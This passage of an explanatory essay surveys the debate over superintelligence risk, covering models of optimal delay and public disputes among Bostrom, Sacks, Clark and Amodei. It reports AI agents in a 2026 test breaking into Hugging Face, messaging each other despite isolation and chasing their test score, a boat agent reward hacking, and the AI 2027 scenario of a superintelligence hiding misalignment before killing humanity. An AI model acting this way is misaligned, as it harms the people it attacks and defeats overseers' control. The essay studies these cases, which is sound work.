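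The strongest reply available to the optimists is that defenders will have AI too. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has suggested using trusted AI systems to monitor the others and stay ahead of them. thezvi agrees with Barak that people would lose control on the present path, but adds that the plan would need a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. The plan also assumes that the monitors are trustworthy, so the argument about defences partly depends on the argument about values.

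### Can people learn from their mistakes?

Most technologies became safer because people survived the accidents and learned from them. Altman expects AI to develop just as gradually. In *The Gentle Singularity* he writes that exponential progress always looks vertical when people look ahead and flat when they look back, although it is one smooth curve. He thinks society is resilient and adapts quickly. But he also wants researchers to solve the alignment problem before companies make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so he does not think adaptation alone will be enough.

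Yudkowsky and Soares think the usual method fails here. They argue that engineers can practise only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that their methods must then work on the first one powerful enough to do so. They compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can reach for repairs once it has left the ground.

Alexander helped write a detailed story of such a failure, *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its darker ending, as Pinker recounts it, a superintelligence waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. Then, in 2030, it decides that humans are in its way and kills almost everyone with biological weapons that have already spread unnoticed. The attack resembles Kurzweil's two-stage attack by nanomachines. Earlier in the story, in 2027, researchers find evidence that a previous AI system is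 misaligned, and the evidence leaks to the public, but the committee overseeing the project decides to carry on.

The two sides disagree about how the risk of disaster changes from one AI system to the next. Suppose companies build ten increasingly powerful systems, each with a 5 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of getting through all ten is about 60 percent. If the lessons from each system halve the risk of the next, the chance rises to about 90 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares think neither assumption fits. They expect the risk to be low until a system can win and very high for the first one that can, so good results with the early systems give little reason for confidence.

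How far those early results apply to more dangerous systems depends on how suddenly the danger arrives. In a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argued that the book's case depends on a sudden jump in ability and that its authors do little to defend that assumption. MacAskill made a similar complaint. If abilities grow gradually, the first dangerous system will be much like the last harmless one, so methods that worked on the harmless system have a fair chance of still working. Yudkowsky had acknowledged in his interview with Scientific American that MIRI's worry might prove unnecessary if methods for controlling weaker AI carried over to superhuman AI.

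Bensinger and colleagues reply with the history of the board game Go. Within about a year, AI systems went from never having won a match against any human professional to never losing one against the best. This shows that a machine may stay near the human level only briefly, though Go has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games against itself. Even gradual progress would not entirely remove the problem. An army officer planning a coup may obey orders for years, until he has enough support to succeed. If an AI system could plan in this way, a small gain in ability might produce a large change in its behaviour.

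### How each side reads the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later published a technical report and let METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigate briefly. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

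In *Will AI Kill You?*, Singal describes the incident as a small example of what the alarmed had long predicted. The agents let nothing, including the law, stop them from pursuing their task, though they had no malice towards Hugging Face. Amodei also saw the incident as a warning. According to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives it as one reason for slowing AI progress. His other reason was that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human help.

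Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, draws a different conclusion from another break-in, in which an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. He considers the danger real but mundane, and thinks AI companies make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". Pinker's view is similar. According to IT之家's summary, he counts cyberattacks, poorly restrained agents and bioterrorism among the serious risks, and recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

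The incident supports the alarmed most clearly about values. OpenAI wanted to measure a skill, and its agents pursued the measurement in a way OpenAI had not intended, which is how training can produce the wrong goals. But an interest in how one test is scored is very different from a lasting plan to take over the world, and an optimist can reasonably treat it as a fault that engineers will learn to correct. The agents' cooperation is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to use some AI systems to guard others, because the guards may cooperate with the systems they are supposed to watch.

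The evidence on learning from mistakes is mixed. People discovered the attack, investigated it and changed their practices, and OpenAI paused some of its training. This is what Altman's gradual path should look like. But Singal writes that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face got in touch, and that it then gave METR surprisingly limited access. Learning from accidents requires companies to notice them and to let outsiders see what happened. The incident also cannot show how a system capable of defeating humanity would behave, because these agents were not capable of that.

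### Is slowing down possible, and would it help?

Kurzweil rejects a general halt. In *The Singularity Is Near* he argues that only a totalitarian government could enforce one, and that researchers would carry on in secret, where the most dangerous uses would probably dominate. He does accept narrow bans in principle, as part of what he calls "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up particular dangerous abilities, such as building nanomachines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

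Thiel's fear of world government is a stronger version of the same argument. New Humanist also warns that frightened democracies may adopt emergency powers and keep them after the fear has passed. It argues that new AI laws should be open to challenge and easy to reverse, and notes that the European Union's AI Act requires periodic reviews but has no expiry clause. In *against doom and pause ai*, segyges raises a smaller objection, that campaigns for a pause make it harder to get support for better measures, such as safety tests and research into how AI models work.

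Yudkowsky once shared the doubt that a ban could work, telling Scientific American that he did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. By 2025 the case for a ban was stronger, because the most powerful AI systems required huge data centres with specialized chips that only a few companies could make. In their book, he and Soares propose barring anyone from running more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Countries would enforce the rule by treaty and, as a last resort, by force.

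Such a limit would become less effective as researchers found ways to build AI with less computing power. Suppose the limit allows only a thousandth of the computing power that a dangerous system needs, and better methods cut this need by two-thirds every year. The limit would stop working after a little more than six years. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also want to stop research into more efficient methods. This research would be much harder to monitor than data centres, and stopping it would bring their plan closer to what Kurzweil and Thiel fear. A shorter delay would require less control, but it would help only if people used the time to learn how to make AI safe.

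Many people who disagree about the danger want policies between these extremes. Alexander favours better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI development, and Pinker wants independent oversight, clear responsibility for harm and human control, according to IT之家. Amodei's position has changed the most. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he wanted democracies to gain a lead in AI and use it to set the terms for everyone else. Two years later he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" so that safety work could keep up. China rejected his call, according to a Rest of World headline that Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

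## How can the same hope argue for speed and for delay?

If superintelligence would cure diseases and end ageing, a slower pace means more people die before it arrives. But a slower pace also saves lives if researchers use the time to make extinction less likely. How long to wait depends partly on whose lives count, so greater hope for the singularity is not always a reason to hurry. Suppose two people hope for the same future and agree about the danger. On one plausible set of numbers, the one who counts only people alive today should wait about 11 years, and the one who counts everyone who might ever live should wait about 160.

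### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked what humanity loses when it develops technology slowly. He reached his main figure in four steps:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10¹³ stars.
2. With advanced nanotechnology, a planet-sized computer could use the energy of one star to perform about 10⁴² operations per second.
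3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸.
4. If each of these minds lives for about a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

Bostrom also gave a figure for readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person. If each star supported ten billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

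Despite this apparently overwhelming argument for hurrying, Bostrom concluded that people who want to maximize total well-being should put safety first. Let *N* be the number of people who could live at any one time, *T* the number of years the future could last, and *p* the chance that humanity survives to enjoy it. The expected value of the future is then proportional to *pNT*. A delay of *d* years that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point changes this to (*p* + 0.01)*N*(*T* − *d*). Both expressions contain *N*, so it cancels when we compare them, and the choice is the same whether the future holds ten trillion people or 10³⁸.

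The acceptable delay depends on how long the future could last, and galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years and survival is otherwise almost certain, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point justifies a delay of 10 million years. If the chance of survival is only 50 percent, the same gain justifies a delay of almost 20 million years. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years". By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by as little as one part in a billion.

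This result holds only if people care almost as much about the distant future as about the present. Someone who values each year 1 percent less than the year before would require a one-year delay to reduce the risk by up to one percentage point before accepting it. The result also depends on counting it as a loss when people who could have existed never do. Some critics object that sums this large could justify almost anything.

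By the same reasoning, a permanent ban would be extremely harmful, since a lasting loss of humanity's prospects is an existential disaster, just as extinction is. If a pause has a 1 percent chance of never ending, that chance alone does about as much expected harm as 10 million years of delay. Someone who counts all future people should therefore worry far more about whether a pause will end than about how long it lasts.

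### Counting only people alive now

In the same paper, Bostrom considered a "person-affecting" view, which holds that our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of actual people, but it does not wrong the generations that never exist.

Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day comes to about 55 million a year, or roughly 0.7 percent of a world population of some 8.2 billion. If superintelligence would end those deaths, and we count only people alive today, a year's delay must lower the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. This is almost seven million times the reduction that was enough when all future people counted.

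We can apply the rule one year at a time. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. The first year removes two percentage points, so waiting is worthwhile. After ten years the risk is 7 percent, and another year would remove only 0.7 points. Around then, people who consider only those alive now should stop waiting.

Some of the rule's omissions make haste look better than it is. Superintelligence might never produce the cure, and if the chance that it does is only 50 percent, delay causes half as many deaths on average and the threshold falls to about 0.33 points. The rule also counts every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose superintelligence would give each of them ten more years, while extinction would take forty years from the average person. Measured in years of life, the threshold is then about 0.17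 points. This correction disappears if the cure makes everyone young again, because a 90-year-old who dies just before it arrives loses as much as a child would.

Superintelligence might also cause harms short of extinction, such as leaving people under a permanent dictatorship or with no say in how machines run the world. If a year of preparation makes these outcomes less likely too, it is worth more than the rule suggests. But a nuclear war or an engineered epidemic could kill many people during the delay, and a superintelligence that went well might end a great deal of suffering as well as death.

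### Jones on wealth and longer lives

Optimists expect other benefits besides longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses two deliberately simple models to ask how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth.

In the first model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10 percent a year, but each year it runs carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Society chooses how long to run the AI and then keeps the standard of living it has reached. Because the yearly gain is ten times the risk, another year is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption. Jones estimates that Americans currently value it at about six times, or roughly $250,000 compared with yearly consumption of $40,000. As people get richer, they care more about staying alive and less about further consumption,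 so eventually they should turn the AI off.

When they should do so depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. In one version, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, an assumption economists call logarithmic utility. Under this assumption, a year of life becomes worth ten times consumption only after consumption has grown 55-fold. This takes 40 years, by which time the total risk of extinction has reached one in three.

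In another version, extra consumption loses value faster. Well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption divided by today's level. It is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. Society should then stop the AI after only four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should never start the AI in either version.

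In his second model, Jones considers whether society should adopt AI permanently, with the whole risk of extinction coming at the start. If AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, well-being would rise by only a sixth in the version with the limit of 7. That gain could justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction if incomes would otherwise stay the same. Jones assumes that incomes would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, which lowers the acceptable risk to about 7 percent. So even infinite wealth would not justify a large risk of extinction when people are already fairly well off.

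Longer lives raise the acceptable risk. With the same assumptions about well-being, an AI that increases growth to 10 percent a year justifies a risk of 4.9 percent. If it also halves the yearly death rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years and the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent. A person's second million dollars adds less to their well-being than the first, but in this model a second century of life is as good as the first. Someone who cared only about expected years of life would accept up to a 50 percent risk of immediate death to live 200 years instead of 100. Jones's figure is lower mainly because he gives less weight to later years.

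Jones includes people who are not yet born, but doing so does not always lead to the caution Bostrom urged in 2003. In Jones's model of infinite wealth, greater concern for the future lowers the acceptable risk from about 7 to 3 percent if AI leaves death rates unchanged. If AI also halves the death rate, greater concern raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because Jones's society must adopt AI now or never, and refusing it deprives every later generation of a longer life. In *Astronomical Waste*, people who wait still get almost the whole future. The prospect of an enormous future can therefore support either speed or delay, depending on whether people who wait can still adopt the technology later.

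Jones admits he leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each individual faces the same chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones says this could justify more caution.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds growth without AI and the option of a pause to the first model. Jones had assumed that growth stops when the AI does. In one of Houlden's cases, letting incomes grow by 2 percent a year without AI reduces the best time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tests a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause does more harm than good in most cases, but the losses are much smaller than the gains in the other cases, where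 it raises the value of the future by up to 3.27 percent. Houlden warns readers not to take these figures literally, but they do show that a pause has to lower the risk, since merely postponing it gains little.

### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom returned to the person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), more than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*. He compares AI development to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which people can safely refuse to play. In reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, he points out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

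He assumes the average person now has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he expects it to restore people's youth and keep their yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. They would then live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone right away, launching it now gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. This exceeds 40 years if *x* is below about 97 percent.

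That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, and few of those alarmed by superintelligence want to give it up forever.

Bostrom therefore asks how long people should wait. In one case the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, as in the example above. He finds that people should launch after 8.1 months, whereas the simple count of deaths suggested about ten years. Most of the difference comes from the death rate. To represent 40 years of remaining life, his model has 2.5 percent of people die each year from the start. Among 8.2 billion people, that would be about 205 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent. At that rate, his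 formula gives a wait of about 11 years. Death rates among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is probably somewhat shorter, but it is still far longer than eight months.

The next table keeps the same falling risk and varies only whose losses count and how quickly waiting causes them. A good outcome is equally desirable in every row. The first two rows assume a future of a billion years or more.

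| Whose losses count | What a year of waiting costs | Best time to wait |
|---|---|---|
| All future people, with no other danger of extinction | One billionth of the future | About 160 years |
| All future people, with a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.1 percent of the expected future | About 29 years |
| People alive now, at today's death rate | 0.76 percent of them | About 11 years |
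| People alive now, at the death rate in Bostrom's model | 2.5 percent of them | About 8 months |

The 160 years is not a forecast, because no field of research improves at a steady rate for that long. The second row shows that even someone who counts all future people should not wait indefinitely if other dangers could end humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) reached a similar conclusion from an earlier model. It found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more.

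Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the work. In one of his scenarios, research cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first few months, then 25 percent for a year, and then 5 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and ends when the rate drops to 5 percent. Bostrom calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing before using it widely.

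A policy of developing AI quickly and pausing later works only if developers can stop when the time comes. Bostrom says that a leading company could use up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, but he admits that current leads are a few months at most. Developers could therefore move quickly as planned and then fail to pause.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

Launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who would rather wait, whereas a patient who chooses surgery normally risks only their own life. A healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07 percent chance of dying this year gains from a year's delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. For someone in their late eighties with a 10 percent chance of dying, the delay has to lower it by more than about ten points. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick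 or poor have more reason to hurry than those who are young and comfortable, and he adds that a society should launch earlier if it gives extra weight to its worst-off members. But he does not say who has the right to accept the risk on everyone else's behalf.

Another weakness is that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would make a longer delay worthwhile. If people expected the effects of ageing to slow by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive. His case for a short wait therefore depends on no such breakthrough happening soon, but he does not estimate how likely one is.

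In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He admires Bostrom and credits him as an influence. Others also read the paper as a recommendation. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, introduced it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, with the words "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

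Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving research into secret military programmes or creating a powerful system of control to enforce it. He gives much less space to how calls for a pause might do good, so readers understandably took the paper as an argument for speed.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader questioned why the paper makes the person-affecting view so central. A reply that appears to be Bostrom's says he would not argue that the view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. The choice of view matters because a government cannot use the calculation to decide what to do until someone has decided how much weight to give future people.

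### Did Bostrom change his mind?

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made him one of the best-known people warning about AI. It explains at length how a machine with the wrong goals could escape human control, and it ends by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority. *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines that the transition to superintelligence has gone well and considers what people would find worth doing if technology could meet every practical need. His 2026 paper considers what people alive today would lose if that transition came late. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls this "a striking evolution in his thinking".

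Bostrom's moral argument has changed much less than the order of these works suggests. He favoured an early superintelligence in 2002, and in *Astronomical Waste* he wrote that someone who cares mainly about existing people should emphasize speed, because those people must live long enough to benefit. Even the closing sentence of the 2014 book says that reducing existential risk comes first "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective", where "impersonal" means that possible future people count too. In a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse that perspective too, but left it out because the paper was already so long.

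His answer changed mostly because he asked a different question, so both answers can be right. In 2003 and 2014 he mainly asked how to protect the whole future, and his answer was to make the arrival of superintelligence safe. In 2026 he asked how living people could expect to live longest, and his answer was to wait only briefly in most cases.

His forecasts do seem to have become more confident. In 2003 he argued only that people should give at least a 1 percent chance to breakthroughs that would let some of them live long enough to share in a cosmic future. By 2026 he thought that curing all diseases and reversing ageing would become "realistic and imminent" once superintelligence was guiding science. Campaigners were demanding a worldwide halt when he wrote this, and he lists the danger that a short moratorium might turn into a permanent ban. A permanent ban would worry him on either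 view, because people alive now would lose their chance of a much longer life and humanity would lose most of its possible future.

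## How does each side describe the other?

The optimists and the alarmed argue about each other's character almost as much as about machines. Their charges fall into four kinds: bad motives, bad psychology, bad reasoning, and opinions that put everyone in danger. Some of these charges are easier to test against evidence than others.

### Joy meets Kurzweil

The first widely publicized clash began politely in the autumn of 1998, when Kurzweil and Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, spoke at the same conference and met in the hotel bar. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle answered that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil as an inventor. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and after reading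 it Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in Wired magazine, Joy (2000) warned that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from nuclear weapons in two ways: they can copy themselves, and small groups could make them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large factories.

Joy described the optimists as gifted people carried away by their work. He wrote that scientists in "the rapture of discovery" often fail to see what their inventions will lead to, and he compared them to the physicists who went on building the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat. He thought many leading advocates of the new technologies lacked humility and common sense. When he showed his friend Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, the passages that troubled him, Hillis replied that the changes would come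 gradually and people would get used to them. Others told Joy that his worries were nothing new, and he wrote that he didn't know where these people hid their fear.

In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), Max More accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier work on future technologies, and of slighting the people who had thought hardest about them.

Kurzweil (2000) was milder. In *Promise and Peril*, he wrote that he shared Joy's concerns and had helped bring them to Joy's attention. In public discussions he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. He objected only to Joy's remedy, arguing that giving up whole fields would be "economic suicide". They disagreed about the "granularity" of what people should give up. Joy wanted limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, while Kurzweil favoured the narrow bans that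 he later defended in *The Singularity Is Near*.

Kurzweil also offered a theory of his opponents' feelings. He wrote that people often go through three stages when they think about future technology: wonder at what it could do, dread of its dangers, and finally the realization that they must proceed carefully. He repeated the theory in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. This is a friendly way to describe an opponent, but it implies that Joy's alarm is a phase that a sensible person leaves behind. Yudkowsky does not fit the theory, because he became more alarmed the longer he worked on the problem.

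Joy and Kurzweil may have differed less in their estimates of the danger than their reputations suggest. Joy reported that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and added that people had always accused Kurzweil of being an optimist. Taken literally, this allows an almost 50 percent chance of failure. Joy cited it alongside the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of extinction was at least 30 percent, and found neither figure encouraging.

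In their reply to Joy, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Each side waited for the day when it could say "I told you so". In a dispute about extinction, only the optimists can hope for that day, because if the pessimists are right and nobody listens, no one will be left to admit it. This may be partly why people argue so much about who deserves trust now.

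### Baptists, bootleggers and "decels"

By 2023 the tone had hardened. In June the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm a16z funds AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the firm's site. He called the development of AI "a moral obligation".

Andreessen described his opponents with a story economists tell about Prohibition. Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol because they believed drink ruined lives, while bootleggers supported it because they could sell illegal alcohol at a high price. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would make more money if regulation kept out new companies and free, open-source models. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and that anyone who is paid to warn about AI is probably one of them.

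This account is more careful than simply accusing the alarmed of lying, because it accepts that many of them are sincere. But it doesn't establish whether they are right. Alcohol did ruin lives, regardless of who profited from banning it. The alarmed could also make the same argument about their opponents, that sincere people who want to cure diseases provide moral cover for investors who want no rules.

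In October 2023 Andreessen went further, writing in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that any slowing of AI would cost lives and that allowing deaths that AI could have prevented was "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress, though he added that these enemies were bad ideas, not bad people.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Its name parodies effective altruism, a movement that funds AI safety research among other causes. E/acc followers use cruder terms for people alarmed about AI, calling them "doomers" or "decels". "Decel" is short for "decelerationist" and rhymes with "incel", an insulting word for a sexually frustrated man.

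"Doomer" describes what someone expects and "decel" describes the policy they favour, but people who use the words often ignore the difference. Someone can favour safety tests without expecting doom. Yudkowsky and Soares expect doom if companies carry on, but they wrote a book because they thought governments could still prevent it. Critics often call Dario Amodei of Anthropic a doomer, yet in *The Adolescence of Technology* he warns readers against "doomerism".

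People who fear the singularity also use harsh language about the other side. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter in which it described an "out-of-control race" to develop AI and objected to leaving decisions about it to unelected technology leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2024 that the company was "recklessly racing" to be first. Others compare AI companies to people playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, a comparison Bostrom tried to answer with his example of surgery.

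A company is reckless if it takes a risk too large for the likely benefit, so an optimist can answer that accusation by arguing that the risk is small. Accusing a company of gambling with other people's lives also raises the question of whether those people consented, which a low estimate of the risk does not fully answer.

### Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, argued for both hope and fear in a talk in Berkeley, published on 13 October 2025 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He recalled seeing frightening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding only clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "true creatures", powerful systems that nobody can fully explain or predict.

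Clark called himself "a true technology optimist". He expected AI to go further than almost anyone thought, and believed people could make it work for them. But he was also "deeply afraid", for several reasons. In 2016 he and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, had described an AI that learned to steer a boat in a racing game. It scored more by driving in circles and hitting the same targets, so it kept doing this, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark saw no real difference between that boat and a language model that pursues an imperfect measure of helpfulness. He also pointed out that AI systems had begun to write parts of the software for their successors, and that Anthropic's newest model sometimes seemed to be aware that it was a tool.

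He asked AI companies to listen to the public, and the public to force companies to publish what they knew about lost jobs, harm to children and misbehaving systems. He also observed that a public crisis makes it politically safer to pursue more ambitious policies.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, replied on X the next day, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when companies turn rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. Sacks held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

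Sacks responded to Clark's essay about what machines might do by making a claim about why Clark had written it. Clark had also questioned the other side's motives, though more gently, writing that many people "desperately want to believe" that AI is harmless, and that some were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that it is just a tool.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a large donor to the Democratic Party, then praised Anthropic as "one of the good guys", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Sacks responded that Hoffman had paid for legal attacks on Trump. Within a week, Sacks had shifted his main charge from commercial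 advantage to politics, claiming that the real issue was Anthropic's plan to bring in "Woke AI" and other AI regulations through Democratic states.

On 21 October, Amodei (2025) answered without naming Sacks. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, he wrote that Anthropic had backed SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and exempts every company with yearly revenue below $500 million. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

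Sacks continued the dispute in November by blaming hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to the headline of an article by Roytburg (2025), *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, he was alleging a $1 billion plot to brainwash the public. Within about a month, Clark and Sacks had each accused the other side of paying to mislead people.

### The same quarrel in 2026

*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the dispute flared up again in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Sacks called the alleged prediction "hubristic". Anthropic's head of communications called the account "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks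 pointed out that Amodei had not directly denied it. The account is second-hand and Anthropic disputes it, so it deserves little weight. Even if Amodei did make the prediction, it would be evidence of arrogance and ambition rather than of invented dangers.

Amodei replied to his critics on X that Silicon Valley libertarians such as Baker tend to see all regulation as slowing technology and helping big companies, while people outside that "bubble" tend to see it as a check on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple, because the effect of regulation depends on what the rules are.

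Sacks answered that an agency for AI would be like the DMV, where American drivers queue for their licences, and that models would wait in line for approval while China pressed ahead. He said that Amodei thinks advanced AI is "too powerful to distribute", whereas he and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". On this account, the two men agree that the technology is extraordinarily powerful but disagree about who should hold it.

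The following table sorts the charges from these exchanges and the kinds of evidence that bear on them.

| Kind of charge | Against the alarmed | Against the optimists | What could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad motive | They spread fear to win rules that shut out rivals | They deny danger because they profit from AI | Who gains from particular rules, and what people say when it costs them money |
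| Bad psychology | They are stuck in dread | Discovery and wishful thinking carry them away | Experiments on feelings and judgements of risk |
| Bad reasoning | Their forecasts fail, or nothing could disprove them | They ignore the risks | Past predictions and published writings |
| Dangerous consequences | They will cost lives and lose the race with China | They may get everyone killed | The effects of past warnings and rules, but not the worst case |

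### Who gains from which rules?

The charge that alarmed advocates profit from fear is too general to test unless someone names a specific rule and works out who pays for it.

If complying with a law cost every company $2 million a year, a startup with revenue of $20 million would lose 10 percent of it. A company with revenue of $500 million would lose 0.4 percent, and Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $7 billion a year in October 2025, would lose about 0.03 percent. Without an exemption, such a law would heavily favour large companies, as Sacks fears. SB 53 removes the worst of this effect because the startup pays nothing, but among the companies it covers, the smallest still bear the heaviest burden relative to revenue.

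The charge of capture looks weak for this law. It would be stronger against a system that made every developer wait for a licence, because a rich company can survive a long delay and a startup may not. Amodei is right that the answer depends on the rule. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, quotes him as saying of the same law that he did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". The remark shows that he expected the accusation, but he would have had reason to say it whether his company was sincere or calculating.

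Anthropic could also gain in ways unrelated to startups. In an October 2025 statement, Amodei supported keeping advanced American chips out of China, which would hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic also refuses to sell its AI services to Chinese-controlled firms, which he says costs it significant revenue in the short term. 404 Media writes that many critics of the AI industry think frightening talk makes the companies seem more powerful and valuable. This gain is hard to measure because a reputation for dangerous products might attract investors but put off customers.

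People who accuse others of seeking regulatory capture may also have a financial interest, since investors in AI companies can profit from the absence of rules. 404 Media found it hard to accept complaints about capture from Sacks and Elon Musk, who had influenced policy much more directly by working for the president. Political spending by both camps later made it easier to suspect either side of self-interest.

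A better test of sincerity is whether people speak out against their own interests. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares in the company as a result. In 2000 Joy wrote that there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers", and as the chief scientist of a computer company he had little to gain from alarming people about computers. Twenty-five years later Sacks accused Amodei's company of profiting from publicizing the dangers. Both could be right about their own time, since Joy had no AI to sell and Amodei does. But even proof of a financial motive would not settle whether the danger is real.

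### Ignored risks and failed forecasts

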